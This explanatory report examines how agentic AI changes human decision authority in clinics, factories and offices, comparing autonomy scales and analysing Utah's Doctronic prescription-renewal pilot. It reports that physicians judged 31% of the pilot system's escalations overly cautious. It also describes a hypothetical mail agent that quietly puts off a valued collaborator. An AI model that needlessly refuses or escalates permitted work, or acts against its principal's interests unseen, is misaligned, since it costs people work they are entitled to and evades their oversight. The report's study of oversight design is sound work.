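# Human agency in healthcare, manufacturing and knowledge work under agentic AI

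## What agentic AI is and what it means to keep agency at work

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal with some independence from its user, by planning steps, using software tools and taking actions. For example, an agentic system could read a patient's record, find a drug interaction, draft a changed prescription and send it to the pharmacy, whereas a chatbot that only answers a doctor's question about the interaction is not agentic. Human agency at work is a person's real power to set goals, make decisions and change or stop what happens in their work. Agentic AI affects this power when it takes over steps that a physician, a machine operator or a lawyer used to take and could have taken differently.

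### One turn of the loop

The agents now entering workplaces generally have a large language model at their centre, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), developers add to the model instructions, a memory, tools that connect to other systems, and controls on what the agent may see and do.

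Suppose a maintenance planner in a factory gives such an agent the goal of getting a vibrating pump repaired before the weekend. The agent plans to look up the pump's history, check for the spare part and find a technician. It then makes a tool call, a structured request to another program, to search the database of work orders. The reply, called an observation, shows that somebody opened an order for this pump two weeks ago and that the order is waiting for a bearing. The agent therefore doesn't open a second order. It checks the stock system, finds no bearing and drafts a purchase request. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, meets a limit or hands the case back to the planner.

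A decision-support tool using the same sensor data would estimate the chance that the bearing fails this month and show the planner the figure, and she would do the rest. In conventional automation, a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that controls machinery, might cut the pump's power whenever vibration passes a set value. It acts without human approval, but that does not make it an agent, because an engineer specified its response in advance and the response is the same every time.

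*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes agents by this closed loop. Agents revise their behaviour as observations change, whereas single model calls and fixed automation scripts do not. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths, because the model selects each step as it goes. The planner therefore cannot read an agent's path before it runs, as she could with a script.

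Authors disagree about what counts as an agent, and IMDA says there is no consensus. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, require an agent to plan, remember, choose tools, evaluate intermediate results and adapt to them; a system that merely calls tools or chains several model outputs does not qualify. The medical ethicists Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, reserve "agentic AI" for networks of agents and call a single one an "AI agent". Other authors use the two terms interchangeably, which is simpler, since what a system does affects the person at work far more than how many agents it contains.

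Two agents with the same tools can differ greatly in how much they leave to people. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, attributes an agent's independence to how it is configured, not to the tools within its reach. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reach and independence as separate dimensions and give each a numbered scale. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings. It works almost unattended but cannot alter official records. Another can update records and send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. They also treat reversibility separately from approval; a manager's signature on a payment does not make the money easier to recover.

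### Doing, deciding, intervening and answering for it

The word "agency" is ambiguous because engineers also apply it to machines. Safin and Balta use it for what a system can perceive and affect. Philosophers, as Ranisch and Salloch explain, usually mean the capacity to act intentionally, and they dispute whether software can have it. Human agency at work does not depend on settling that dispute. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines human agency as the power to set goals and final authority over crucial choices, and adds that people's choices must truly shape the outcome.

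That last condition is the hardest to meet. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies an older distinction between formal and real authority to the question of whether the worker who performs a task may act on the AI's output, or whether the output goes to a supervisor instead. Workers can also have formal authority without real authority. For example, a hospital's rules may give a nurse the final say while the software and the pace of the ward leave her no time to exercise it.

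Before agents, one person in a skilled job often did the task, made the decisions, could stop the work and answered for it afterwards, but these roles are quite easy to separate.

Doing the task means carrying out its steps. For example, a technician fits the part that a scheduling agent selected, at the hour the agent set. She does the work, but she did not choose the job and cannot cancel it, and the production manager is responsible for the schedule.

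Decision authority is the right to issue the decision that takes effect. A finance manager who approves a payment prepared by an agent has this authority, even though he did none of the preparation, he cannot recall the money once the bank has sent it, and the finance director answers to the auditors. According to Baydili and colleagues, a clinician keeps decision authority when an agent drafts an order set (a bundle of tests and treatments) for approval, but not when the agent places the order itself.

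The ability to intervene is the power to change or stop an action, and a person can have it without the other two. For example, a planning agent may set the order of products on a production line while robots assemble them. An operator with an emergency stop within reach can halt the line, even though she cannot choose what it makes next and is not responsible for the plan. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report from Singapore's AI safety institute, likewise lists "interruptibility", meaning that people can stop, pause or reverse an agent's action, separately from human approval of high-stakes steps.

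Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether or not one made it. Liability, the legal duty to pay or be sanctioned for harm, is narrower. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. In one of the three roles Lee identified, the AI system made a consequential decision and the worker had to explain it to the people downstream. Lee calls this accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker keeps the responsibility after the authority has moved to the system.

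The separation is older than language models. Beller, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, based their account of shared control on four similar concepts: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Organisations also divide accountability on purpose. In a case published by IMDA, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for having oversight in place, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the specialist who requests a draft must check and approve it before anyone relies on it. This is the firm's own description of who should do what, so it is weak evidence of how well the division works when a bad paragraph passes review.

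### In the loop, on the loop

The safeguard meant to keep people in charge is usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three sources that have since merged. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that trains the model.

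The phrase "in the loop" is still used loosely. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes being in the loop as continuous, active participation in critical decisions, and being on the loop as monitoring and intervening when necessary. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "in the loop" even when the AI drives the decisions and humans step in only selectively, which many readers would call "on the loop".

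Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete the action until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps from a well-known scale of automation. In one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. In the next, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The two may look nearly identical on a screen, but if the operator is away, nothing happens in the first case and the action goes through in the second.

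One person can be both in the loop and on the loop in a single afternoon. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit files, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command, a direct instruction to the computer, is permanent for that project or command, unless the system flags a later command as suspicious. Once an engineer approves a command, they mostly move from being in the loop to being on the loop for that command.

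Neither position guarantees agency. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt Baum and Laux's scheme and conclude that an approval step provides no oversight when people approve as a matter of routine, because their approval is required but they decide nothing.

Both positions also assume that there is a moment at which a person can act, and that someone can identify it. For a tool that reads a scan or scores a loan application, that moment is obvious, since it lies between the output and the decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often have no such moment. Its example is a secretary agent that sorts a research leader's mail, answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she is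 doing her old job again, with an extra system to check. If she instead reviews the overall pattern every so often, she may find out only after the harm is done that the agent has been putting off a valued collaborator, through messages none of which was the decision by itself.

Even when a person has a chance to intervene, they may not have the right information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later tool call. In the pump example, the planner could approve "order the bearing" and never see that the agent had entered the wrong part number.

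Baum, Kiener and their co-authors propose moving much of the human control to before and after the agent acts. They build on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a human supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Of these functions, monitoring is the one people perform worst over long periods, and monitoring an agent also takes up the time that delegation should save. So the research leader would set operating limits beforehand, including the conditions for escalation, when the agent must hand a case to her instead of deciding it. She would revise these limits after inspecting what happened. Baum and Laux class setting such limits as another form of being on the loop, but the term is clearer if it is kept for the person who watches while the system runs.

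The proposal is a philosophical account, and nobody has yet shown that it works in an office or on a ward. Designers can also build moments for a person to act into an agent's work, and IMDA advises them to require approval before irreversible actions, high-stakes actions and unusual behaviour. These moments exist only where a designer, manager or user has put them, and that choice does much to determine how much a worker still decides.

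### The three sectors

Clinical work is the work of physicians and nurses, which covers diagnosis, treatment, orders, monitoring and patient care. Factory work is the work of machine operators, production planners, maintenance staff and the process engineers who decide how a line runs. Knowledge work is the broadest of the three and covers professional work with information, mainly in software, law, finance and consulting.

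Healthcare, manufacturing and knowledge work overlap. Ranisch and Salloch describe a hypothetical patient with pelvic pain whose case passes through a network of agents, some dealing with symptoms, radiology and pathology, others with scheduling and insurance. Hospitals therefore do office work too, as do factories, which buy parts, keep accounts and write software for their own machines. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, describes industrial agents mostly as coordinating the work around the machines. They route jobs, check stock and suggest a technician, while established control systems still run the equipment. Such an agent may have more in common with one in a law firm's back office than with a robot in the same factory. A result about appointment booking is therefore weak evidence about prescribing, even within the same hospital.

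### What each kind of evidence can show

Usage data record at scale what systems do or could do. A count of 177,000 tools gives a good picture of the actions agents can take, but it is a poor guide to who approved them because, according to the study, an agent's independence depends on how it is configured.

Trials and other comparative tests can show whether a system changes results. Baydili and colleagues give more weight to randomised trials and prospective studies, which follow a system in live care, than to tests on old records, because a system can be accurate on past cases without benefiting patients. They found that most work on clinical agents was proof-of-concept or evaluated single tasks, and that few prospective studies covered whole workflows.

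Interviews and field studies can reveal what scores leave out. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the task repetitive, and they still doubted whether their corrections mattered after the researchers improved the interface. Short laboratory sessions could easily miss such lasting doubts. Neither this study of eight tutors on one statistics course nor Lee's 16 interviews can show how common their findings are.

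Surveys reach more people and record what they believe. Ranisch and Salloch cite surveys in which many clinicians worry that AI could undermine their connection with patients, but these surveys don't measure whether it does. Position papers are further removed from observation. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Much of that research concerns older systems, so applying it to agents is partly inference.

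Companies' own accounts should be read with the most care. The industrial software firm IFS and its subsidiary TheLoops use the phrase "digital co-worker" for their agents. TechTarget calls the phrase vendor hype, though useful shorthand. It also reports that few industrial agents have reached production, partly because companies cannot yet prove that the agents work reliably there.

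## Scales that measure how much a person decides

Engineers have long tried to express a person's share of control as a number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry's levels of driving automation follow the same idea.

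Four newer scales deal with AI agents. One covers computer work in general, one covers agents of any kind, one covers clinical work and one covers factories. Each has five levels, but they measure different things.

### Need, role, permission and capability

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study from Stanford University, introduced the Human Agency Scale. It measures how much human involvement a task needs:

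- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person form an equal partnership that does better than either alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

On Shao and colleagues' scale, the numbers rise with human involvement, whereas on the other three scales they rise with the machine's involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that a high level is no better than a low one. The level also depends on how good agents currently are, so a better agent can move a task from H4 to H2 even if no one changes who may decide what.

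*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Its example keeps the agent, its tools and the request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, the same at every level and changes only how the user and agent work together. At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for a summary or a piece of code. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can edit the agent's part or take it over. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer, who can only read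 the activity log and switch the agent off.

The difference between L3 and L4 is subtle. An L3 agent asks the user what a report should look like, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability, but their proposed test does not fully separate the two. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds help until the agent passes a set score. A weak agent built to run alone would fail at first and end up at a lower level, even though nobody had given the user more say. The test therefore partly measures how much help is needed, as the Human Agency Scale does.

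*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sets out five levels for clinical work, based on who has the authority to execute an action and whether a person authorises the particular case. A0 is informational support, such as displaying a patient's recent blood pressure readings. A1 is advisory decision support, such as recommending a drug. A2 is human-confirmed execution, A3 is bounded delegated action, and A4 is adaptive autonomous management, which would fit an agent that adjusts a patient's doses over months as new readings arrive. The levels apply to each pair of task and action within a workflow rather than to a whole product, so the same system could be at A1 for changing a dose, A2 for renewing a prescription and A3 for reminding the patient to book a blood test.

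*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies factory agents by what they can accomplish. An L1 agent retrieves documents and runs calculations when instructed. An L2 agent completes a well-defined task within set boundaries. An L3 agent handles a whole area, such as production scheduling or fault diagnosis, and adjusts its plans as results come in. An L4 agent coordinates several processes, machines and information systems, and an L5 agent improves its own knowledge and strategies from experience.

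Ren and colleagues also describe what people still do at each level. People make the final decisions at L1, deal with unexpected cases at L2, generally confirm safety-critical operations at L3, supervise major failures and high-risk operations at L4, and govern how the agent changes itself at L5. These roles do not define the levels, so a cautious factory could require a person to approve everything an L4 agent does. Most factories are some way from the upper levels, since Ren and colleagues describe current industrial applications as early-stage and often reliant on predefined workflows.

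### Where advice ends and delegation begins

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a physician reads a recommendation to continue amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and writes the prescription herself. At A2, the system prepares a prescription that the pharmacy could fill and holds it until she authorises it. Her authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. She has decision authority at both levels, but moving to A2 shifts the extra work from agreeing with the system to disagreeing with it.

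The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the system may act without anyone authorising that case at the time. Suppose the physicians at a clinic sign a protocol in January that lets an agent renew prescriptions for any patient whose readings and kidney tests fall within set ranges. They have authorised renewals in general, but when the agent renews one patient's amlodipine in June, nobody authorises that renewal. This is A3, a standing delegation within operating limits. The veto window that Baum and Laux describe has the same effect, because a renewal would go ahead if the physician did nothing.

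Bulk approval is harder to classify. A physician who selects forty renewals and presses "approve all" acts explicitly and at the time, but she may not have considered any of the patients. On a strict reading of "case-specific", these renewals have crossed the delegation boundary, even though the software records forty signatures. Nobody yet knows whether different assessors would classify such cases the same way. Liu and Liu leave that question to independent evaluation. Their worked applications show how to reason about a level, but they don't show that delegated action is safe.

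### Three tasks on four scales

Three examples show how far the scales diverge. In a clinic, an agent checks a patient's latest readings and drafts a renewal of a blood-pressure prescription, which a physician must sign. In a metal-stamping plant, when a press breaks down, an agent moves its jobs to other presses and sends the new schedule to the shop floor. The agent needs the planner's approval only if an order would ship late. In a software team, a developer and a coding agent write a bug fix together and edit each other's work. Once the developer approves the fix, the agent merges it into the team's shared code.

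| Scale | What it measures | Renewing the prescription | Rescheduling the press | Merging the software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Agency Scale (Shao and colleagues) | Human involvement the task needs | H2 if the record is complete; H4 if the agent cannot do without facts that only the physician knows | H2 if the plant's data are complete; H4 if the agent cannot do without the planner's knowledge | H1 if automatic tests can settle whether the fix works; H3 if the pair does better than either alone |
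| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | The user's role | L4, approver | L4, approver | L2, collaborator |
| Clinical gradient (Liu and Liu) | Authority to execute | A2 | A3, by analogy | A2, by analogy |
| Industrial levels (Ren and colleagues) | What the system can accomplish | L2, by analogy | L3 | L3, by analogy |

The entries apply the published definitions to these set-ups and are not ratings from the studies. Two of the scales can be used outside their own sector only by analogy. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a scale for software engineering, from AL0 to AL4, with levels also based on authority.

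No table could convert levels on one scale into levels on another, because cases at the same level can differ in how much the person decides. The physician and the planner are both approvers, or L4, on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the physician authorises every renewal and the planner authorises hardly any of the new schedules. L4 covers both because it includes signing off consequential actions as well as helping an agent that is stuck. The prescription and the software change are both at A2, but the developer helped write what she approves, whereas the physician receives a finished draft. The press agent and the coding agent have the same capability level, but only the press agent may act without approval.

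The scales also respond to different changes. If the clinic adopts the January protocol, the renewal moves from A2 to A3. The physician may remain an L4 approver, because the agent still sends her the abnormal readings. The capability level and the H number stay the same, because neither the task nor the agent has changed. If the clinic instead installs a better model and keeps its rules, the capability level may rise and the H number may fall, while A2 and L4 stay the same.

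"Level 3" can mean an equal partnership, a human consultant, a bounded delegation or an expert scheduling system, depending on the scale. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, it marks the move from advice to delegated execution on a scale that runs from L0 to L5. Role names also vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale whose second level is "AI as a consultant", whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is the user. A scale can also change when others adopt it. Feng and colleagues' observer can only switch the agent off, but in Safin and Balta's adaptation the observer can intervene and reviews the exceptions that the system flags.

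### What workers and experts think people are needed for

Shao and colleagues used the Human Agency Scale to build WORKBank, a database of workers' and experts' views on agents. They began with the 18,796 task statements in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They used a language model to help remove occupations that do not mainly use computers and tasks that cannot be completed on a computer. They also removed infrequent tasks, leaving 2,131.

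Between January and May 2025, the researchers recruited workers through LinkedIn and two online platforms for paid participants and freelancers. Each worker answered questions aloud about their job and then rated tasks they knew from it. After they dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents, WORKBank held ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, with at least two rating each one.

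Workers and experts gave the same H level for only 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% and a lower one for about a quarter. H3, equal partnership, was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts' most common choice was H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Lawyers most often chose H3 for their own work, while experts most often chose H2 for it. Both groups rarely chose H5. Among workers, it was the most common choice only for editors, and among experts, only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

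Workers were still open to automation. When asked separately how much they wanted an AI system to do a task for them completely, their average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for favourable answers was to free up time for high-value work.

Shao and colleagues report the workers' H levels as what workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A payroll clerk may believe that corrections need her judgement and still be glad to stop making them. Before answering, respondents also considered whether a task involved physical action, expertise, uncertainty or contact with people, which also concern what the task requires. The result is therefore better evidence that workers think more human involvement is necessary than experts do, and weaker evidence of how much agency workers want.

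Ratings of single tasks are also imprecise. Many occupations had only ten to twelve respondents, and each participant rated about four tasks, so the level for one task often depends on a few people. The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Shao and colleagues calculated that, after allowing for respondents' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation. The figure rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but this was to be expected because they had selected tasks that workers agreed about and rated far from the average.

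The experts' ratings are more dated than the workers' because the experts judged the agents of early 2025, which were far less capable than today's. Their H5 rating for mathematicians is out of date.

WORKBank covers knowledge work much better than clinical or factory work. Shao and colleagues define agents as software that cannot act physically, and they kept only tasks that someone can do on a computer. This excludes examining a patient, giving an injection or changing the tool in a press, and leaves largely the desk work around these jobs. The medical occupations include medical transcriptionists, medical secretaries and health informatics specialists. In industry, quality control systems managers rated their desire to automate defect tracking at 4.5 out of 5, while mechanical engineering technicians gave 1.67 to calculating the capacities that equipment needs. The study provides little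 evidence of how much involvement nurses or machine operators think necessary in the physical part of their jobs.

### The approver who never refuses

Suppose the physician signs 2,000 of the agent's renewals in a year and refuses none. She remains at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale whatever she does, because the level describes how the agent involves her. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for this level. For an approver who always says yes, the top two levels differ very little. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can enable an L4 agent to earn money with a simple approval, its risk is similar to that of an L5 agent that earns money alone.

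Liu and Liu's gradient handles this better in principle, because A2 requires informed authorisation, which the physician has not given if she signs without reading. But nobody can tell from a log of signatures and times whether she understood what she signed. The problem would not show up on the Human Agency Scale, which concerns what the renewal needs, or on the industrial levels.

A clinician who goes a year without refusing any of an agent's draft prescription renewals may still be exercising real judgement. The agent may receive only straightforward renewals and get them right, or she may correct the dose in a draft instead of refusing it. But if she has eight seconds per patient, or a manager who questions every refusal, her authority is mostly formal. The refusal rate is zero in all of these cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to test experimentally what she does with a wrong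 draft and find out whether she has the time, information and standing to refuse it.

Baydili and colleagues argue that oversight is most meaningful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, in contrast to a nominal review at the end. But the physician's signature can be nominal even though it comes before the pharmacy dispenses anything, so the position of the approval step doesn't settle how much the physician decides either.

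A scale of formal authority also covers only one person or role, and others may lose more control over decisions. In the stamping plant, the planner can be an approver while the press operators, who used to settle the order of jobs with their supervisor, now receive it from the agent. No level on the four scales records that loss. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, "human or AI", so when one agent requests work from another, the two may collaborate closely at L2 with no person involved. Under the January protocol, the physicians who wrote the ranges have more influence over renewals than the colleague on duty in June, but A3 applies to the renewal regardless of who set the limits.

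The level of autonomy also doesn't indicate what is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for trial participants. Two tools could produce these at the same level of autonomy, but their errors would have very different consequences. An agent's authority can also change while it is working, whereas a fixed level records only what the agent may usually do. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes that an agent's permissions should depend on the patient's condition and on how much can still be corrected, so that a critical event may immediately suspend its power to act.

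Instead of a single number, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what a robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow can proceed without input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable. This would distinguish between the planner, the physician and the person who wrote the limits. But it would still list the physician as the approver even if she does not read the drafts.

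## Approving each case or delegating in advance in clinical work

A prescription normally involves recommending a treatment, authorising it and carrying it out. For example, a heart specialist recommends a blood-pressure drug, a family physician signs the prescription and a pharmacist dispenses the tablets. Decision-support software only recommends, so its errors have no effect until a person acts on them. An agent that also authorises treatment removes the safeguard of having a person approve the recommendation.

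The move from case-by-case authorisation to standing delegation is the step from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient. Medicine used standing delegations long before AI agents existed. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. Case-by-case approval can also be cursory. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve renewals from a queue with limited review of recent tests, although precise national data are scarce. The Office made these points in defence of a pilot it supervises, but they still matter because an agent that renews prescriptions may replace careful review in some clinics and cursory approval in others.

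### The agreement between Utah and Doctronic

That pilot is the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic is a telehealth company whose cooperating AI agents ask patients about their health and can refer them to a physician by video. The state hopes that faster renewals will mean fewer missed doses and less routine work for clinics.

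The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, although its heading kept the word "draft". It ran for 12 months, and either the Office or Doctronic could end it at any time.

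The Division agreed not to enforce certain Utah rules, including those on unlicensed practice, while Doctronic's system authorises renewals within the agreed terms, but it did not give the software a medical licence. Doctronic loses this protection from enforcement if it breaks the terms. The agreement does not waive any federal law, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

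Doctronic must report to the Office every month how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of these a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a patient's prescription for amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, has run out. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Before the system asks about her prescription, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.

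An outside company verifies the patient's identity, and she uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the image and checks that the name is hers. If it can't do both, it turns her away with an email address for technical support. Otherwise, it queries Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

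The system then asks why she takes amlodipine, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It checks her other drugs and supplements for interactions, and asks about allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

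Anyone with the records could check some of these limits, such as whether the system had renewed a drug that was not on the list or had changed a dose. Other limits depend on the system's own assessment. It must escalate when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement gives no values for those thresholds. A pharmacist reading the renewal could not tell how close it came to one.

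The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and they have full authority to escalate it to a Utah-licensed physician through a direct channel that Doctronic must provide. However, that physician works with Doctronic, the company that issued the renewal.

The physician who wrote the original prescription has no role in this process, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to inform them. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an opinion article from *JAMA Health Forum*, physicians often use the expiry of a prescription to bring a patient in and check on other health problems. The agreement does limit how many times a patient may renew a drug before seeing a clinician in person or by video. However, that clinician need not be the one who knows the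 patient, and the original physician loses some control over when the patient returns.

### The drugs it can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from melatonin and vitamin E to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The list excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum of May 2026, it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

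Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list included four drugs for which the Office proposed laboratory checks in the same memorandum. It proposed that patients on apixaban and two similar drugs have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

The Office proposed these rules after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs. For apixaban and similar drugs, the system would have to ask about bruising, bleeding, signs of a stroke and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would get only 30 days' supply at first and have to see a physician at about day 90. The system could not renew short tapering courses of steroids, and a patient on long-term prednisone would need a visit at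 day 60 and then every quarter. The Office also wanted to take flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, off the list, and it later removed both flecainide and the sedative butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

These proposals would replace one broad permission with different limits for different drugs. Clinicians and regulators would decide in advance which facts about a patient on apixaban must stop a renewal, even if no physician sees her case that day.

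### From approval beforehand to review afterwards

Physicians review the system's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

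Delegation in advance begins in phase two. Physicians would still read every case, but a patient could already be taking the tablets when her physician found a mistake. A promise that doctors review 100% of cases therefore does not show whether anyone authorises each one beforehand.

Published accounts disagree about when the system may cross that boundary. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that drew on Politico's reporting, physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The threshold in the signed agreement is instead a number of patients across all drugs. The Office has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. The Office's FAQ describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions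 in total, which doesn't match the agreement either.

Under the original rule, 250 patients renewing mostly statins and blood-pressure tablets could have been enough to allow apixaban renewals without physician approval, even if physicians had reviewed hardly any apixaban renewals. The new rule prevents this between drug groups, but the same problem may remain within a group. The formulary attached to the agreement puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin, so if the groups follow those classes, 250 aspirin renewals would count towards the threshold for apixaban.

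The sample of 250 cases is also small for detecting rare harm. If the system made a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, 250 independent cases would have a 78% chance of containing no such error. Even across the 1,250 patients originally planned for phases one and two, with one renewal each, that chance would be 29%. Phase one can show whether the system often goes wrong, but it can't show that serious errors are rare enough to be acceptable across millions of renewals.

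The agreement also sets no minimum acceptable rate for the things Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. For newer pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, the Office requires at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases before a company can apply to advance.

### What the first five months showed

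Before the pilot, the main evidence for Doctronic's system came from the company. Its proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, and both company founders were among the study's authors. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan did in 99.2%. These results impressed the Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the results are weak evidence that the system can identify when a patient should stop taking a drug they have used for years.

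In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of renewals. The percentages have different denominators and are easy to misread, so the last column below converts each into a share of all cases.

| Cases counted | Result | Share of those cases | Approximate number per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | System recommended renewal | 72% | 72 |
| Recommended for renewal | First physician agreed | 91% | 66 |
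| Recommended for renewal | First or second physician found renewal appropriate | 97% | 70 |
| All cases | System escalated without recommending renewal | 28% | 28 |
| Escalated | Physician judged escalation appropriate | 69% | 19 |
| Escalated | Physician judged escalation overly cautious | 31% | 9 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They were assessing their company's product, though they may well have been careful. The agreement does not require them to reach their own view before seeing the system's recommendation, so automation bias could explain some of the cases in which they agreed with it.

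The figure rose from 91% to 97% because a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing, and usually found the renewal appropriate. No second physician checked the cases the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% is the better measure of how often a single physician would have signed what the system proposed.

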